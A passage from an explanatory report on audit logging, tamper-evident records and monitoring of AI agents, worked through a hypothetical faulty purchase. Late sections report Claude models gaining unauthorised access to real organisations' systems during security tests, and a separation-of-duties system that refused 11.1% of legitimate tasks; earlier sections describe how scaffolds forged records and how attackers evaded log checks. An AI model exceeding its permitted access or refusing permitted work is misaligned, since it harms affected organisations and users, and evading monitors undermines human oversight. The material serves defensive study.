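Repeated text becomes a bigger problem in longer runs. For a 200-step run, storing the complete input at every step would take about 87 megabytes, compared with about 0.8 megabytes for storing each message once. Images also need far more space than text. If a web-browsing agent saves a 500 KB screenshot at each of 20 steps, 1,000 runs a day would produce about 3.65 terabytes a year.

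If the log stores each message only once, it also needs to record which messages the model received at each call, and in what order, because some scaffolds drop old messages or replace them with a summary when the list gets too long. Without that record, the investigators might assume that the purchasing agent's model still had Ana's original request in its input when it proposed the order.

The company may not know at the start of a run whether the agent will make a payment, which would justify keeping the full text, or only browse a catalogue, for which a summary would be reasonable. It could store the full text of every run at first, and reduce it to a summary after a short period if the agent took no action that was costly or hard to undo. Recording more detail once a system detects suspicious behaviour, as Wang and colleagues suggest, would be too late to capture a misleading search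 result from ten steps earlier.

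## Protecting the log from alteration, loss and misuse

Even a detailed record of Ana's order is weak evidence if somebody could have changed it afterwards. The company may want to blame the payment service, an employee may want to hide a mistake, and an intruder may want to hide a theft. There are five problems to guard against:

- Someone changes a record, for example by turning 48,000 euros into 4,800.
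- Someone deletes a record from the middle of the log.
- Someone cuts off the end, so that the log seems to stop before the order.
- The agent does something that no software records.
- The wrong people read the log.

A log is tamper-evident if people can detect later changes to it. Preventing changes is harder. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, consider it impractical to stop a dishonest operator from altering or destroying records it holds. They add that nobody can detect tampering in a log nobody examines, so the company needs to check its log regularly as well as after an incident.

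### Linking records with hashes

A hash chain links each record to the one before it. If *r*ᵢ is a record, *h*ᵢ its hash and *h*ᵢ₋₁ the hash of the previous record, then:

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *r*ᵢ)

Real hashes are too long to work out by hand, so this example uses a toy version of H that multiplies the previous hash by 31, adds the amount in euros, divides the total by 997 and keeps the remainder. The starting hash is 0. Record 1's hash is 203 and record 2's amount is €48,000, so the total for record 2 is 31 × 203 + 48,000 = 54,293. Dividing that by 997 leaves a remainder of 455, which is record 2's hash.

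| Record | Amount in euros | Stored hash | Correct hash if record 2 becomes 4,800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 | 203 | 203 |
| 2 | 48,000 | 455 | 126 |
| 3 | 650 | 797 | 568 |
| 4 | 3,900 | 691 | 571 |

If someone changes the amount in record 2 but not the hashes, anyone who recalculates the chain will get 126 where the log has 455. If they also replace 455 with 126, record 3 no longer matches. Deleting record 2 breaks the chain too, because record 3 would then give 961.

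The toy hash isn't secure, because an amount of 48,997 euros would also give 455. With a real hash function such as SHA-256, nobody can feasibly find such a match. A real chain also covers the whole record, including the supplier and the time.

But a chain doesn't reveal when records are missing from the end. If someone deletes record 4, the first three records still match their hashes. It also doesn't reveal a change to record 2 if someone replaces all the later hashes with those in the last column. The chain will then be valid, and only a person who had kept the number 691 somewhere else could detect the change.

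*aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that controls agents' permissions and numbers its log records as well as chaining them. Its checking tool finds the first break and distinguishes a gap in the numbers from a wrong link or an altered record. According to the paper, someone with enough access to rewrite the whole table would escape this check unless a copy of the latest hash was kept outside the system.

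### Signatures and changing keys

The company's logging service can sign the latest hash with a private key. An intruder who can edit the log but doesn't have the key can't sign the altered version. But an intruder who takes over the logging machine will probably find the key there.

In 1997, Bellare and Yee described a property called forward integrity, which protects the records made before such a break-in. In a simple version, the key changes after every record:

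1. The logging service starts with a secret key, K₁. The company keeps a copy of K₁ on a separate machine.
2. The service uses K₁ to calculate a code for the first record. Only someone with the key can produce the right code.
3. The service hashes K₁ to make K₂, then erases K₁.
4. It uses K₂ for the second record, and so on.

An intruder who breaks in just before record 500 finds only K₅₀₀. Because hashes can't be reversed, the intruder can't work out K₄₉₉ or forge the codes on earlier records. Investigators can recreate every key from K₁ and check the whole log. *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a method that requires little computation and also makes the earlier entries unreadable to the intruder.

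The intruder can still write false records from number 500 onwards. In the simple version, the intruder could also delete the last 200 records, and the log would look as though the agent had stopped acting. The company has K₁, so it could rewrite the whole log. Crosby and Wallach therefore prefer to assume that whoever keeps the log may be dishonest from the start. That seems the right assumption for Ana's order, because the company is a party to the dispute.

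### Merkle trees and outside checkpoints

The company can protect the log from its own tampering by regularly sending a checkpoint, a short hash of the whole log so far, to someone it doesn't control. If the company later changes or deletes any record covered by the checkpoint, the log will no longer match the checkpoint.

With a hash chain, checking one record against a checkpoint means going through every record between the two. A Merkle tree is much faster. The logging service hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, until it has one hash, called the root. In a log of four records, the company can prove that record 2 belongs by supplying:

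- record 2 itself
- the hash of record 1
- the joint hash of records 3 and 4

The auditor combines these and compares the result with the root in the checkpoint. Each time the log doubles, the proof needs one more hash. For a million records, it needs about 20 hashes (log₂(1,000,000) ≈ 19.9), or 640 bytes with SHA-256. The payment service could check the record of Ana's order this way without seeing any of the company's other records.

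Crosby and Wallach compared the two methods for a log of 80 million events. Proving that one event was in the log could take 800 megabytes of data with a hash chain and 3 kilobytes with their tree. The tree can also prove that a new checkpoint includes everything covered by an old one. It handled 1,750 events per second on one processor core, or 10,500 when the signing was done elsewhere.

The company could still keep two versions of its log and send checkpoints from one to its auditor and from the other to the payment service. Each version would pass every check on its own. To catch this, the recipients have to compare their checkpoints, or the company has to publish the checkpoints in one place where everyone sees the same thing.

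Several kinds of outside party can keep checkpoints. A timestamping service signs a hash together with the time. A transparency log is a public list that can only grow, like the ones that record website certificates. Some systems use a public blockchain. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that an append-only log still requires trust in the operator if the operator runs it. *Mandato* (2026) presents a system that checks agents' actions against signed permissions, with plans for a provider qualified under EU rules on electronic trust services to seal its checkpoints. Under those rules, a sealed checkpoint is presumed intact, which could make it harder to dispute in court.

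If Ana's company makes 1,000 runs a day with 40 records each, it writes about 1,700 records an hour. With hourly checkpoints, up to that many records could be open to alteration at any time. The checkpoints would total 768 bytes a day. The company could also put the log's latest hash in each payment order, so the payment service would receive a checkpoint whenever the agent bought something.

### What the protection costs

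Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, built and tested a system that combines these methods. It chains the records, builds a Merkle tree from every 100 of them and links each tree's root to the previous one. It then puts the resulting 32-byte hash on a public blockchain, with none of the records' content. The researchers added one layer at a time and tried to tamper with logs of 10,000 artificial events:

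| What the log uses | Median time per record | Size per record | Edits detected | Second versions detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text format | 20.3 microseconds | 272 bytes | 0% | 0% |
| More detailed, compact format | 6.0 microseconds | 476 bytes | 0% | 0% |
| The same, with a hash chain | 48.2 microseconds | 477 bytes | 90% | 0% |
| The same, with Merkle trees | 48.8 microseconds | 512 bytes | 100% | 0% |
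| The same, with outside checkpoints | 47.6 microseconds | 512 bytes | 100% | 100% |

The chain failed to detect a change at one of the ten positions tested, the last record, because no later record could expose it. The Merkle tree caught that change because the record no longer matched the hash in the finished tree. An intruder who could rebuild the tree would pass this check, but the outside checkpoint would still reveal the change.

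Compared with the ordinary log, the system adds about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes per record. The paper's abstract gives the added time as 48 microseconds, but that is the total time. For the 40,000 records a day at Ana's company, the system would add about a second of work a day and 3.5 gigabytes of storage a year. About one record in a hundred took much longer, around 30 milliseconds, because the system was preparing a checkpoint. It could do this in the background.

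Using measured computing costs and assumed fees, the researchers estimated that adding a checkpoint every 100 records would cost $6,885 for 100,000 records on Ethereum's main blockchain and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. At one record per second, this would leave at most 100 seconds of records unprotected. A checkpoint every ten records would reduce that to ten seconds and cost about $23 on the cheaper network.

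Most companies probably don't need a blockchain for this. Bindschaedler and colleagues think a hash chain on storage that prevents overwriting is enough for internal audits, and that a timestamping service or transparency log may be cheaper and simpler when the parties agree on one in advance. Ana's company has a contract with its payment service, so the two could easily agree on one. A blockchain is more useful when the parties haven't. The researchers didn't test the alternatives, so their results don't show how much better or worse a blockchain would be.

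A checkpoint also can't restore lost data. If a fire destroyed the company's only copy of the log, the checkpoint would prove that a log had existed but not what was in it, so the company still needs a copy elsewhere.

### Actions missing from a valid log

Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals. Their system protects the records it receives, but it has no record of an action that never reaches the recorder.

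Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that no amount of signing can reveal an action the agent didn't log. On the day of Ana's order, the purchasing agent might have placed three orders and logged all three, or it might have also placed a fourth without permission and not logged it. The log, hashes, signatures and checkpoints would be identical in both cases. Nobody who reads only this log can tell which happened, so the log can't support the claim that every order had permission. *Mandato* suggests that an auditor can verify completeness from its log and checkpoints, but this can only apply to decisions that the system recorded.

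In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a coding agent's scaffold could write false records without invalidating its hash chain. They made the scaffold leave out one of the model's replies in 14 runs and add a sentence the model never produced in another 14. The chain was valid in all 28 runs. A second record, kept outside the scaffold, exposed all 28 falsehoods.

Records can be incomplete without any dishonesty. SWE-agent, a widely used coding scaffold, accepts only one tool call at a time. When a model sent several, the scaffold rejected the reply without recording the reply or the rejection. This and one similar fault left tool calls missing from 19 of 28 records in one set of runs. None of the 16 agent frameworks examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

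Careful reading doesn't reliably detect alterations either. The researchers made one alteration in each of 115 records and showed them to models and people. One model detected 49% of the alterations and wrongly flagged 5% of the unaltered records. Another detected 85% but wrongly flagged 42%. People, judging by majority in groups of three, detected 37% and wrongly flagged 10%.

### Recording an action before allowing it

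One remedy is for the company to send all orders through a gateway that saves each one to the log, waits for confirmation that it is on disk, and only then forwards it to the payment service. Orders would wait whenever the log isn't working, which could delay urgent purchases, but this seems reasonable for an order of 48,000 euros.

The gateway helps only if the agent can't go around it. In their later tests, Dai and colleagues blocked every network route except the one through their recording software, and no outside connection succeeded in 84 runs. The company could also keep the payment credential at the gateway, so the agent never has it. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest, but haven't built, a gateway that runs in protected hardware that can prove which code is running. An outsider could then check that nobody had switched off the recording.

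*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) studies a system that divides an agent's work among four components. One plans an action, another decides whether to allow it, a third carries it out, and a fourth reviews the log on a schedule. The agent can't write to the log or to the component that makes the decisions. Each approval works once, and only for the exact file the reviewer saw. In a test of 117 attempts to evade the rules, 98.3% succeeded without these controls and 7.7% succeeded with them, although a sandbox accounted for much of the improvement. The system also refused 11.1% of legitimate tasks.

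Jing tested the system by breaking parts of it, for example by removing the rules or making the log impossible to write to. The system refused to act in 87.5% of these tests and went ahead in the rest. A company that relies on this kind of safeguard should test it by switching off the log and trying to place an order.

Ordinary technical faults can also lose records. When Jing had several processes write to the same log at once, some records disappeared without any warning:

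| Processes writing at once | Records lost |
|---|---|
| 2 | 9.66% |
| 4 | 21.93% |
| 8 | 31.32% |

The company runs three copies of its purchasing agent, so it could have this problem during normal operation. Jing fixed it by letting only one process write at a time and waiting until each record was on disk. This reduced the losses to zero but made each write take about 4.5 times as long. Hash chains also need writes to happen one at a time, because two processes that add a record to the same previous hash will split the chain. Some damaged lines had also gone unnoticed because the software that read the log skipped them. The company should count such lines and raise an alarm if there are any.

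As a log grows, it can also slow the agent down if the system has to search it before each action. With 50,000 lines, finding the newest approval took 164 milliseconds and finding the oldest took 676. Reading the log backwards cut these times to 0.83 and 228 milliseconds. Jing expected a system that made a few hundred decisions a day to reach 50,000 lines in a month or two. Ana's company, with 40,000 records a day, would reach that size in 30 hours, so it would need an index or a separate file for each day.

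### Comparing two parties' logs

The other remedy is to compare the company's log with one that it doesn't write. The payment service's log is the obvious choice for orders. The companies can match the order numbers and look for differences in both directions:

| Order | Company's log | Payment service's log | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PO-77120 | 48,000 euros | 48,000 euros | The records agree |
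| PO-77121 | No record | 5,200 euros | The company's logging failed, or someone else used the agent's credential |
| PO-77122 | 900 euros | No record | The company's record is false, or the payment service lost its own |
| PO-77123 | 4,800 euros | 48,000 euros | One record is wrong, and an old checkpoint may show whether someone changed it |

Dai and colleagues used the same method to compare a scaffold's records with their own record of model calls, processes and file changes. They fixed the rules before doing 84 new test runs with a model from another company. The method detected 64 of 66 alterations with no false alarms. It worked less well against an attacker who knew the rules. A model that copied genuine sentences from elsewhere in the record escaped detection all 35 times, until the researchers added a rule that each sentence could count only once. They tested only coding tasks of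 up to seven minutes, so the method may be less reliable for longer work.

Watching the model's messages isn't enough if the scaffold also gives the model false information. In another experiment, the scaffold changed the result of a failed software test to a pass before either the model or the log received it, so the record of model calls contained the same false result. The researchers discovered the change in all 11 cases because they had separately recorded whether the test program reported an error. This is a reason to compare the scaffold's log of Ana's order with the payment service's record as well as the model provider's.

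A difference between two logs may not show who was responsible. Zhao gives an example in which an agent's valid log contains three emails while the mail server's log contains four. A person might have sent the fourth from the same account, so Zhao says it is undecidable whether the agent broke the rules. If Ana's colleagues share the purchasing agent's account, the company will have the same problem with order PO-77121.

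Zhao also shows that disproving a claim about an agent takes much less evidence than supporting it. Investigators can disprove the claim that Ana approved every large order if they have a complete list of approvals and find one large order that isn't on it. To support the claim, they need evidence that they have found every large order.

### Who may read the log

The log contains Ana's requests, supplier prices and perhaps private emails that the agent read, so the company also has to limit who sees it. Chan and colleagues suggest limiting both the detail that people can see and the number of records they can open. Someone may need only totals, records without names, or full records with names. They may need every record, the results of an approved search, or a few records that they have to justify requesting. Chan and colleagues think people should get the least access that still lets them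 do their job. For the purchasing agent, this might mean:

| Reader | Detail | Records |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers | Times, errors and versions, without names or messages | All runs |
| Ana | Full text | Her own requests |
| Ana's manager | Totals for the department | None individually |
| Investigators | Full text and names | Runs connected with the incident, once someone outside the department approves |
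| Payment service | The order and proof that it is in the log | The disputed order |

The purchasing systems team runs the agent, so another team should control the log. Otherwise, the purchasing systems team could delete records of its own mistakes. The company should also record who opens the log, and remove passwords and tokens from log entries before saving them.

Encryption can enforce some of these limits. Agent Flight Recorder encrypts each record with a separate key derived from a key for the whole batch. An auditor investigating three records out of a thousand receives three keys and can't open the other records. But this depends on the company's cooperation. If a court orders the company to hand over the batch key, the recipient can open every record in that batch.

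### Privacy against evidence

Chan and colleagues worry that detailed logs could become a tool for surveillance. An agent's work passes through its deployer, so it may be easier to monitor than a person's. If Ana used the agent all day, its log would show what she worked on, how quickly she answered and what she asked about more than once. Her employer could judge her performance using records it kept for investigating mistakes. Governments could misuse such logs too. Chan and colleagues mention one proposal, a data trust, through which users or their representatives would decide how others may use the data.

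Some customers avoid the risk by asking suppliers not to keep logs. Chan and colleagues report that by 2024 some language model providers were offering business customers contracts with no logging of inputs or outputs. These contracts could still allow logs to be kept briefly, and Google's version kept them for 72 hours. The contracts protect trade secrets and personal data, but they also remove an independent record that could be used to check the customer's own log. Dai and colleagues retrieved the model provider's copies of 708 calls, and all of them matched the researchers' own record exactly. Ana's investigators couldn't make this comparison under a no-logging contract.

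A company with such a contract should at least keep its own copy of the model calls for payments. The provider could perhaps delete the text of each call and keep only a hash, so that it could later check the company's copy without storing Ana's messages.

Data protection law also limits what companies can keep. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), logs may count as personal data, for instance when an agent has access to files that identify people. But Chan and colleagues note that logs may have to outlast the agent, because harm can appear long after it acts. The company could keep the full text of payment runs until the deadline for disputing the order has passed. Some laws also set minimum retention periods. If there is a dispute, the company should suspend deletion of the records involved.

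### Erasing content while keeping the chain

Deleting a record breaks a hash chain, which is awkward if the law requires the company to erase Ana's data. The solution in *aiAuthZ* is to keep the content separate from the chain:

1. The system encrypts the content of each record and stores it separately. The chain contains only a hash of the content, along with basic facts such as the decision.
2. When the retention period ends, the system clears the encrypted content. In other designs, it destroys the key, so that nobody can read any remaining copies.
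3. The system adds a new record to the chain, noting the erasure.
4. Anyone can still verify the chain, because the hash of the erased content is still there.

Destroying a key works only if nobody can recreate it. In Agent Flight Recorder, deleting the key for one record achieves nothing while the batch key exists, because the record's key can be recalculated from it. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that the company must destroy or replace the batch key. But in their design the batch key comes from a master key, so the company would have to deal with the master key too. It would be simpler to give each record a random key unrelated to any other. At 40,000 records a day, 32-byte keys would take up less than half a gigabyte a year. The company would also have to destroy every backup of a key.

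It is unclear whether this satisfies the law. According to *aiAuthZ*, a person's right to erasure and an unbroken audit history can coexist. Bindschaedler and colleagues more cautiously say that it depends on the jurisdiction, the retention policy and whether the remaining details can be linked to a person. Even after the content is deleted, the chain might still show that Ana's account placed an order at 9:01 on a particular day. The company could replace her name with a random number and keep the list linking numbers to names elsewhere, so that it could delete her entry later. After that deletion, though, the log would no longer show on whose authority the agent had acted.

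The hashes can also reveal the content they were made from. If the chain contained a plain hash of the price, a computer could hash every whole-euro amount up to 100,000 euros and look for a match in less than a second. To prevent this, the company can add a long random number to the content before hashing it, and destroy that number along with the key.

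## Using the records to monitor agents and investigate failures

A protected log can help Ana's company find out why the order went to the wrong supplier, but it wouldn't have stopped the payment. Real-time monitoring might have, if it had checked the order before the payment service received it. Chan and colleagues stress that a company can monitor this way without storing anything. They compare it to a messaging app whose filter deletes harmful messages without keeping the chat. Some model providers monitored for abuse this way under contracts that ruled out logging.

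A monitor has to assess an agent's actions immediately, so it can detect only problems that are recognisable at the time. Logs let people look later for problems that nobody had thought of when the agent acted, though by then the harm may be done. Investigators who find a new kind of failure in the logs can then add it to the monitor's checks.

Software can also read logs minutes or hours after the agent acts. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats this "asynchronous" monitoring separately from measures, such as sandboxes, that block an action. A check an hour later might be soon enough to cancel Ana's order before the supplier ships the pumps, but it would be too late to retrieve a confidential file that an agent had emailed to a stranger.

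### Four stages of monitoring

A company can put the cheapest checks first and send only the doubtful cases further:

1. **Fixed rules.** Software outside the model compares each proposed action with a list of limits. An order above 30,000 euros, or to a supplier that isn't on the approved list, has to wait.
2. **Comparison with normal behaviour.** The system compares the action with the agent's past actions. If the purchasing agent has always bought pumps from the same six firms, an order to a seventh is unusual even when no rule forbids it.
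3. **Review by another model.** A separate model reads Ana's request, the search results and the proposed order, and judges whether they fit together.
4. **Human review.** A person who has the authority to cancel the order looks at whatever the earlier stages couldn't settle.

Chan and colleagues think real-time monitoring works best for clear rules, such as limits on tools, caps on usage and bans on sending out sensitive information. They would also flag agents that gain considerable influence, for example by starting many sub-agents or using a lot of computing power. Such influence isn't necessarily harmful, but a failure would do more damage. The system could pause the agent until the deployer confirms that the user approved the activity, much as a bank freezes an account when it suspects fraud. The user could ask a person to review any decision to stop the agent.

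The middle two stages roughly match a distinction in Wang and colleagues' survey of agent logs. Some detectors look for statistical or structural signs of trouble and usually classify a run as a whole. Others interpret events in context and can sometimes identify the individual agent or tool call that looks wrong. Those judgements depend on how well the company has organised its records.

Each stage has weaknesses. Someone has to anticipate a problem before writing a rule for it. A comparison with past behaviour will miss a harmful action that looks ordinary, and can raise many false alarms after a legitimate change, such as the new instruction about quick delivery. A reviewing model may repeat the agent's mistake, especially if both use the same underlying model.

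### Why most alerts are false

Even a fairly accurate monitor produces mostly false alerts when harmful actions are rare. Suppose a large deployer's agents take a million actions a day, of which ten are harmful. The monitor detects 95% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones. On an average day, this gives:

- real alerts: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5
- false alerts: 999,990 × 0.005 ≈ 5,000

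Only about one alert in 527 is real. If each alert takes five minutes to check, checking them all takes 417 hours a day, so the deployer needs 52 people on eight-hour shifts. Each of them would check about 96 alerts a day and see a real one once every five or six shifts. They would probably start dismissing alerts without reading them properly, as people do with approval prompts.

The deployer can raise the threshold at which the monitor flags an action, but then it will miss more of the harmful ones. With some invented but plausible settings:

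| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Real alerts a day | False alerts a day | Harmful actions missed | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2% | 9.9 | 20,000 | 0.1 | 1,667 |
| 95% | 0.5% | 9.5 | 5,000 | 0.5 | 417 |
| 80% | 0.05% | 8 | 500 | 2 | 42 |
| 50% | 0.005% | 5 | 50 | 5 | 4.6 |

The right threshold depends on what a missed action costs. If the ten harmful actions are duplicate orders for printer paper, the last row is probably fine. If they are transfers of 48,000 euros each, missing five would cost 240,000 euros a day, far more than the wages of the people needed for the second row.

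Adding a second stage helps more than moving the threshold. Suppose a second model reads the roughly 5,000 alerts in the second row and passes on 95% of the real ones and 2% of the false ones. People would then receive about 9 real alerts and 100 false ones, which one person could check in just over nine hours. The two stages together would miss about one harmful action a day. These figures assume the second model's mistakes are unrelated to the first monitor's, so the deployer should test both together.

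Deployers can also reduce false alerts by monitoring only the actions that matter most. If 10,000 of the million actions are payments, and these include 8 of the 10 harmful actions, applying the original monitor only to payments would produce about 8 real alerts and 50 false ones. The deployer would need another way to find the remaining 2 harmful actions.

These calculations also show why a monitor should rarely block actions on its own judgement. At a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, it would stop 5,000 legitimate actions a day. Blocking is more reasonable when an action breaks a clear rule, or when a short delay would do little harm.

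In practice, nobody knows how many harmful actions there are, so the deployer can't calculate its detection rate from ordinary alerts. Checking a random sample of 1,000 unflagged actions wouldn't help much, because even if the monitor flagged nothing, the sample would have only about a 1% chance of including one of the ten harmful actions. The deployer could learn more by planting known test cases, such as fake orders to an unapproved supplier, and counting how many the monitor catches. The result would apply only to harms that resemble the tests.

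At Ana's much smaller company, the purchasing agent makes about 20,000 tool calls a day. The same false-alarm rate would produce 100 false alerts a day, which would take one person about a working day to review.

### Harms that appear only across several agents

Suppose a notice about low stock reaches all three copies of the purchasing agent, and each orders 15 valves for 9,000 euros. Each order is below a limit of 10,000 euros, so a monitor that checks them one at a time will allow all three. Joining the records by the agent's identifier shows that the company has ordered 45 valves for 27,000 euros. The instance identifiers show that three copies each placed one order, so the company would look for a different fault than if one copy had placed all three.

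Chan and colleagues give examples of monitoring across several companies. One agent that sets a high price may be doing nothing wrong, but a group of agents that do so could be colluding. A monitor could look for prices that move together and use agent identifiers to find which agents had been in contact. Similarly, one agent that moves money quickly may be harmless, but thousands doing so at once could overload a bank or cause a market crash. A single deployer usually can't see either pattern, but a marketplace operator might if agents from different companies identify themselves there.

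Some harms also take a long time to appear. Chan and colleagues imagine an agent that screens job applicants, interviews them and decides whom to hire. Any one rejection may look reasonable, and bias may be clear only after hundreds of decisions or across many employers. If the company replaces the agent partway through those decisions, investigators need to combine the logs of both agents. They would know to do this if the agents' registry entries were linked.

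Researchers have begun to build tools for monitoring agents and investigating failures. Wang and colleagues describe MAStitch, which analyses each agent separately and then combines the results to find anomalies that involve several agents. Another system, AgentLeak, compares agents' final outputs with the messages they send each other, because private information can leak through those messages without appearing in the output. The survey concludes that a handoff between agents is sometimes the source of a problem, even if the analysis blames one agent.

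### How well people and models find the faulty step

After a failure, investigators have to find the agent and the step responsible, a task known as failure attribution. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the mistake step as the earliest step whose error ultimately causes the failure. Step accuracy is how often a method picks that step. Agent accuracy is how often it picks the right agent, which is easier. If the purchasing agent made its mistake in span 2 of Ana's trace and a method picks span 7, also by the same agent, the method has the wrong step but the right agent.

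Zhang and colleagues published the first benchmark for this task, Who&When, in 2025. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) describes it as 184 logs of failed runs, 126 from automatically generated groups of agents and 58 from a hand-built system called Magentic-One. Human experts labelled the agent and step at fault, reaching a consensus over several rounds. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the highest accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the agent and 14.2% for identifying the step.

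Newer methods try to trace how errors spread between agents. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (October 2026) introduced EMFA, which had the highest step accuracy of the methods compared on both parts of Who&When. But every method was still much worse at identifying the step than the agent, and on some of the longer runs EMFA was less accurate than simpler methods at identifying the agent. This may be because it looks for particular patterns of propagation and misses failures that don't follow them.

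Who&When is also small, with only 184 runs. *ReCast* (2026) describes a larger successor, Who&When Pro, with 12,326 failed runs from 15 agent frameworks. Each was originally a successful run that failed after an error was inserted. This gives better evidence of the cause than an expert's opinion, because the same run succeeded without the error. However, a run with one inserted error may be easier to diagnose than a real failure with several causes.

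The scoring can also make these methods look more or less useful than they are:

- *BLADE* (2026) tests methods without giving them the correct answer to the original task. This is realistic when nobody knows what the agent should have concluded, but Ana's investigators already know that the supplier was wrong.
- *DeFA* (2026) and *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) also count answers that are a few steps away from the labelled one. A near miss is still useful to someone who will read the surrounding steps.
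- *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) questions whether each failure has a single correct attribution. It found that models did well when researchers sampled several answers from them and accepted more than one reasonable view.

A company could therefore use these methods to make a shortlist of suspicious steps, but it shouldn't discipline anyone or blame a supplier because a model picked a particular step. It can test the shortlist by rerunning the task, and Wang and colleagues describe three ways to do this. FAMAS runs the same task many times and looks for actions that are more common in the failed runs. DoVer changes the suspected message or plan and reruns everything after it to see whether the outcome changes. SymTrace replays the run from saved states, so that the steps before the change stay the same.

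### Tracing Ana's order

The investigators first quarantine the agent and copy the records. They then use the order number from the payment service to find span 8, the payment, and work backwards. At each step they compare what went in with what came out. If the input was already wrong, they go to an earlier step. If the input was right and the output was wrong, they add the step to their shortlist. Suppose they find the following:

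| Span | What the investigators find | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 8: payment | The payment service received supplier S-2291, as the agent requested | The payment service made no mistake |
| 7: order proposed | The sub-agent had recommended S-2291 | The purchasing agent copied the name correctly |
| 6: name picked | S-2291 had the fastest delivery on the list | The choice fitted the task the sub-agent received |
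| 5: database result | The list included suppliers the company hadn't approved | The database answered the query correctly |
| 4: query written | The query didn't ask for approved suppliers only | The sub-agent hadn't received this requirement |
| 3: sub-agent starts | The task was to find a pump supplier who could deliver within a week | The requirement was already missing |
| 2: search requested | The instructions mentioned both quick delivery and the approved list, but the model passed on only quick delivery | This is the earliest mistake in the run |

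By the benchmark's definition, the mistake step is span 2. The wrong name is first chosen in span 6, so an investigator who stopped there would blame the sub-agent. The edit made to the instructions that morning to favour quick delivery may also have contributed. It happened before the run, so it has no span, and the investigators would find it only through the hash of the instructions.

To test these explanations, the company disconnects the payment service and reruns the task from span 2, with the original supplier list, 20 times for each version. The results might be:

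| Version | Runs that chose an approved supplier |
|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 4 of 20 |
| Instruction about quick delivery removed | 12 of 20 |
| Approved-list requirement added to the sub-agent's task | 19 of 20 |

Both changes help, but passing on the requirement helps more. The company should therefore make the scaffold add the approved list to every supplier search instead of relying on the model to mention it. Reversing the morning's edit alone would leave the agent choosing an unapproved supplier in 8 of 20 runs.

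The company's payment policy also failed. The payment record shows that version 17 allowed the order, so the policy either had no rule about suppliers or didn't apply it. Investigators who looked only for the faulty agent would miss the policy failure.

### Four incidents during security tests

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) is a first-hand account of four incidents. In each, a Claude model was taking a cybersecurity test built by the same outside partner. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the model to the open internet, and it gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards of the released versions.

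| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 causes an incident that Anthropic doesn't identify until August |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses three other incidents after searching about 141,000 transcripts |
| August | While collecting transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and their risks, Anthropic finds some that its search had missed, and with them the January incident |
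| 9 September | Anthropic publishes its assessment, which includes a search of about 481 million transcripts |

Anthropic had the transcript of the January incident all along. It meant to check every cybersecurity test in which Claude might have had internet access, but the AI agent it used to find those tests missed a set. A separate record of each test's network connections might have identified the missed tests without a search of the transcripts.

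In the wider search, software first looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts, which would have taken a person about 77 working years at one minute each. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

This is good evidence that such incidents were rare, but weaker evidence that there were only four. If the search had an independent 50% chance of detecting each incident, it would find all four about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). The four also came from one partner's tests, so they may resemble each other more than they resemble any undiscovered incident. And if the first stage wrongly removed a transcript, Claude never reviewed it. Wang and colleagues warn of this problem in long-log analysis generally, because later stages can't recover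 evidence that an earlier stage discarded.

The transcripts could establish which model was running, what its instructions were and what it did, but they are less conclusive about why it did it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to poor operational security, and partly to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. Recorded reasoning alone can't confirm this account of the models' behaviour, but Anthropic could test it by rerunning the task in a closed environment with different instructions about internet access. Investigators would also need the organisations' own logs to learn the full effects on them.

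A smaller set of records is easier to examine. In a separate case, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access during testing. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. People can read 43 transcripts in full, and with a problem in about one in five, they would face few false alerts.

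### What outsiders can judge

In August 2026 Anthropic argued, partly on the basis of monitoring, that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (aims or behaviour that their developer didn't intend). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models weren't yet capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of its safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

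The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they were judging its account of the monitoring and not the underlying records. The internal version included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the published one, and these led METR to think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful reader of only the published report could therefore have trusted the monitoring too much.

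Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it redacted nothing, and METR didn't change its conclusions during Anthropic's checks before publication. Still, a reviewer who depends on the company for access can't easily find out what else the company has left out.

Two other METR reviews had related problems. In May, METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's February argument that the risk from AI automating research was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion, largely because of evidence from elsewhere, but found Anthropic's own evidence inadequate. It also reported that Anthropic's summary of a staff survey had counted a missing answer as a "no".

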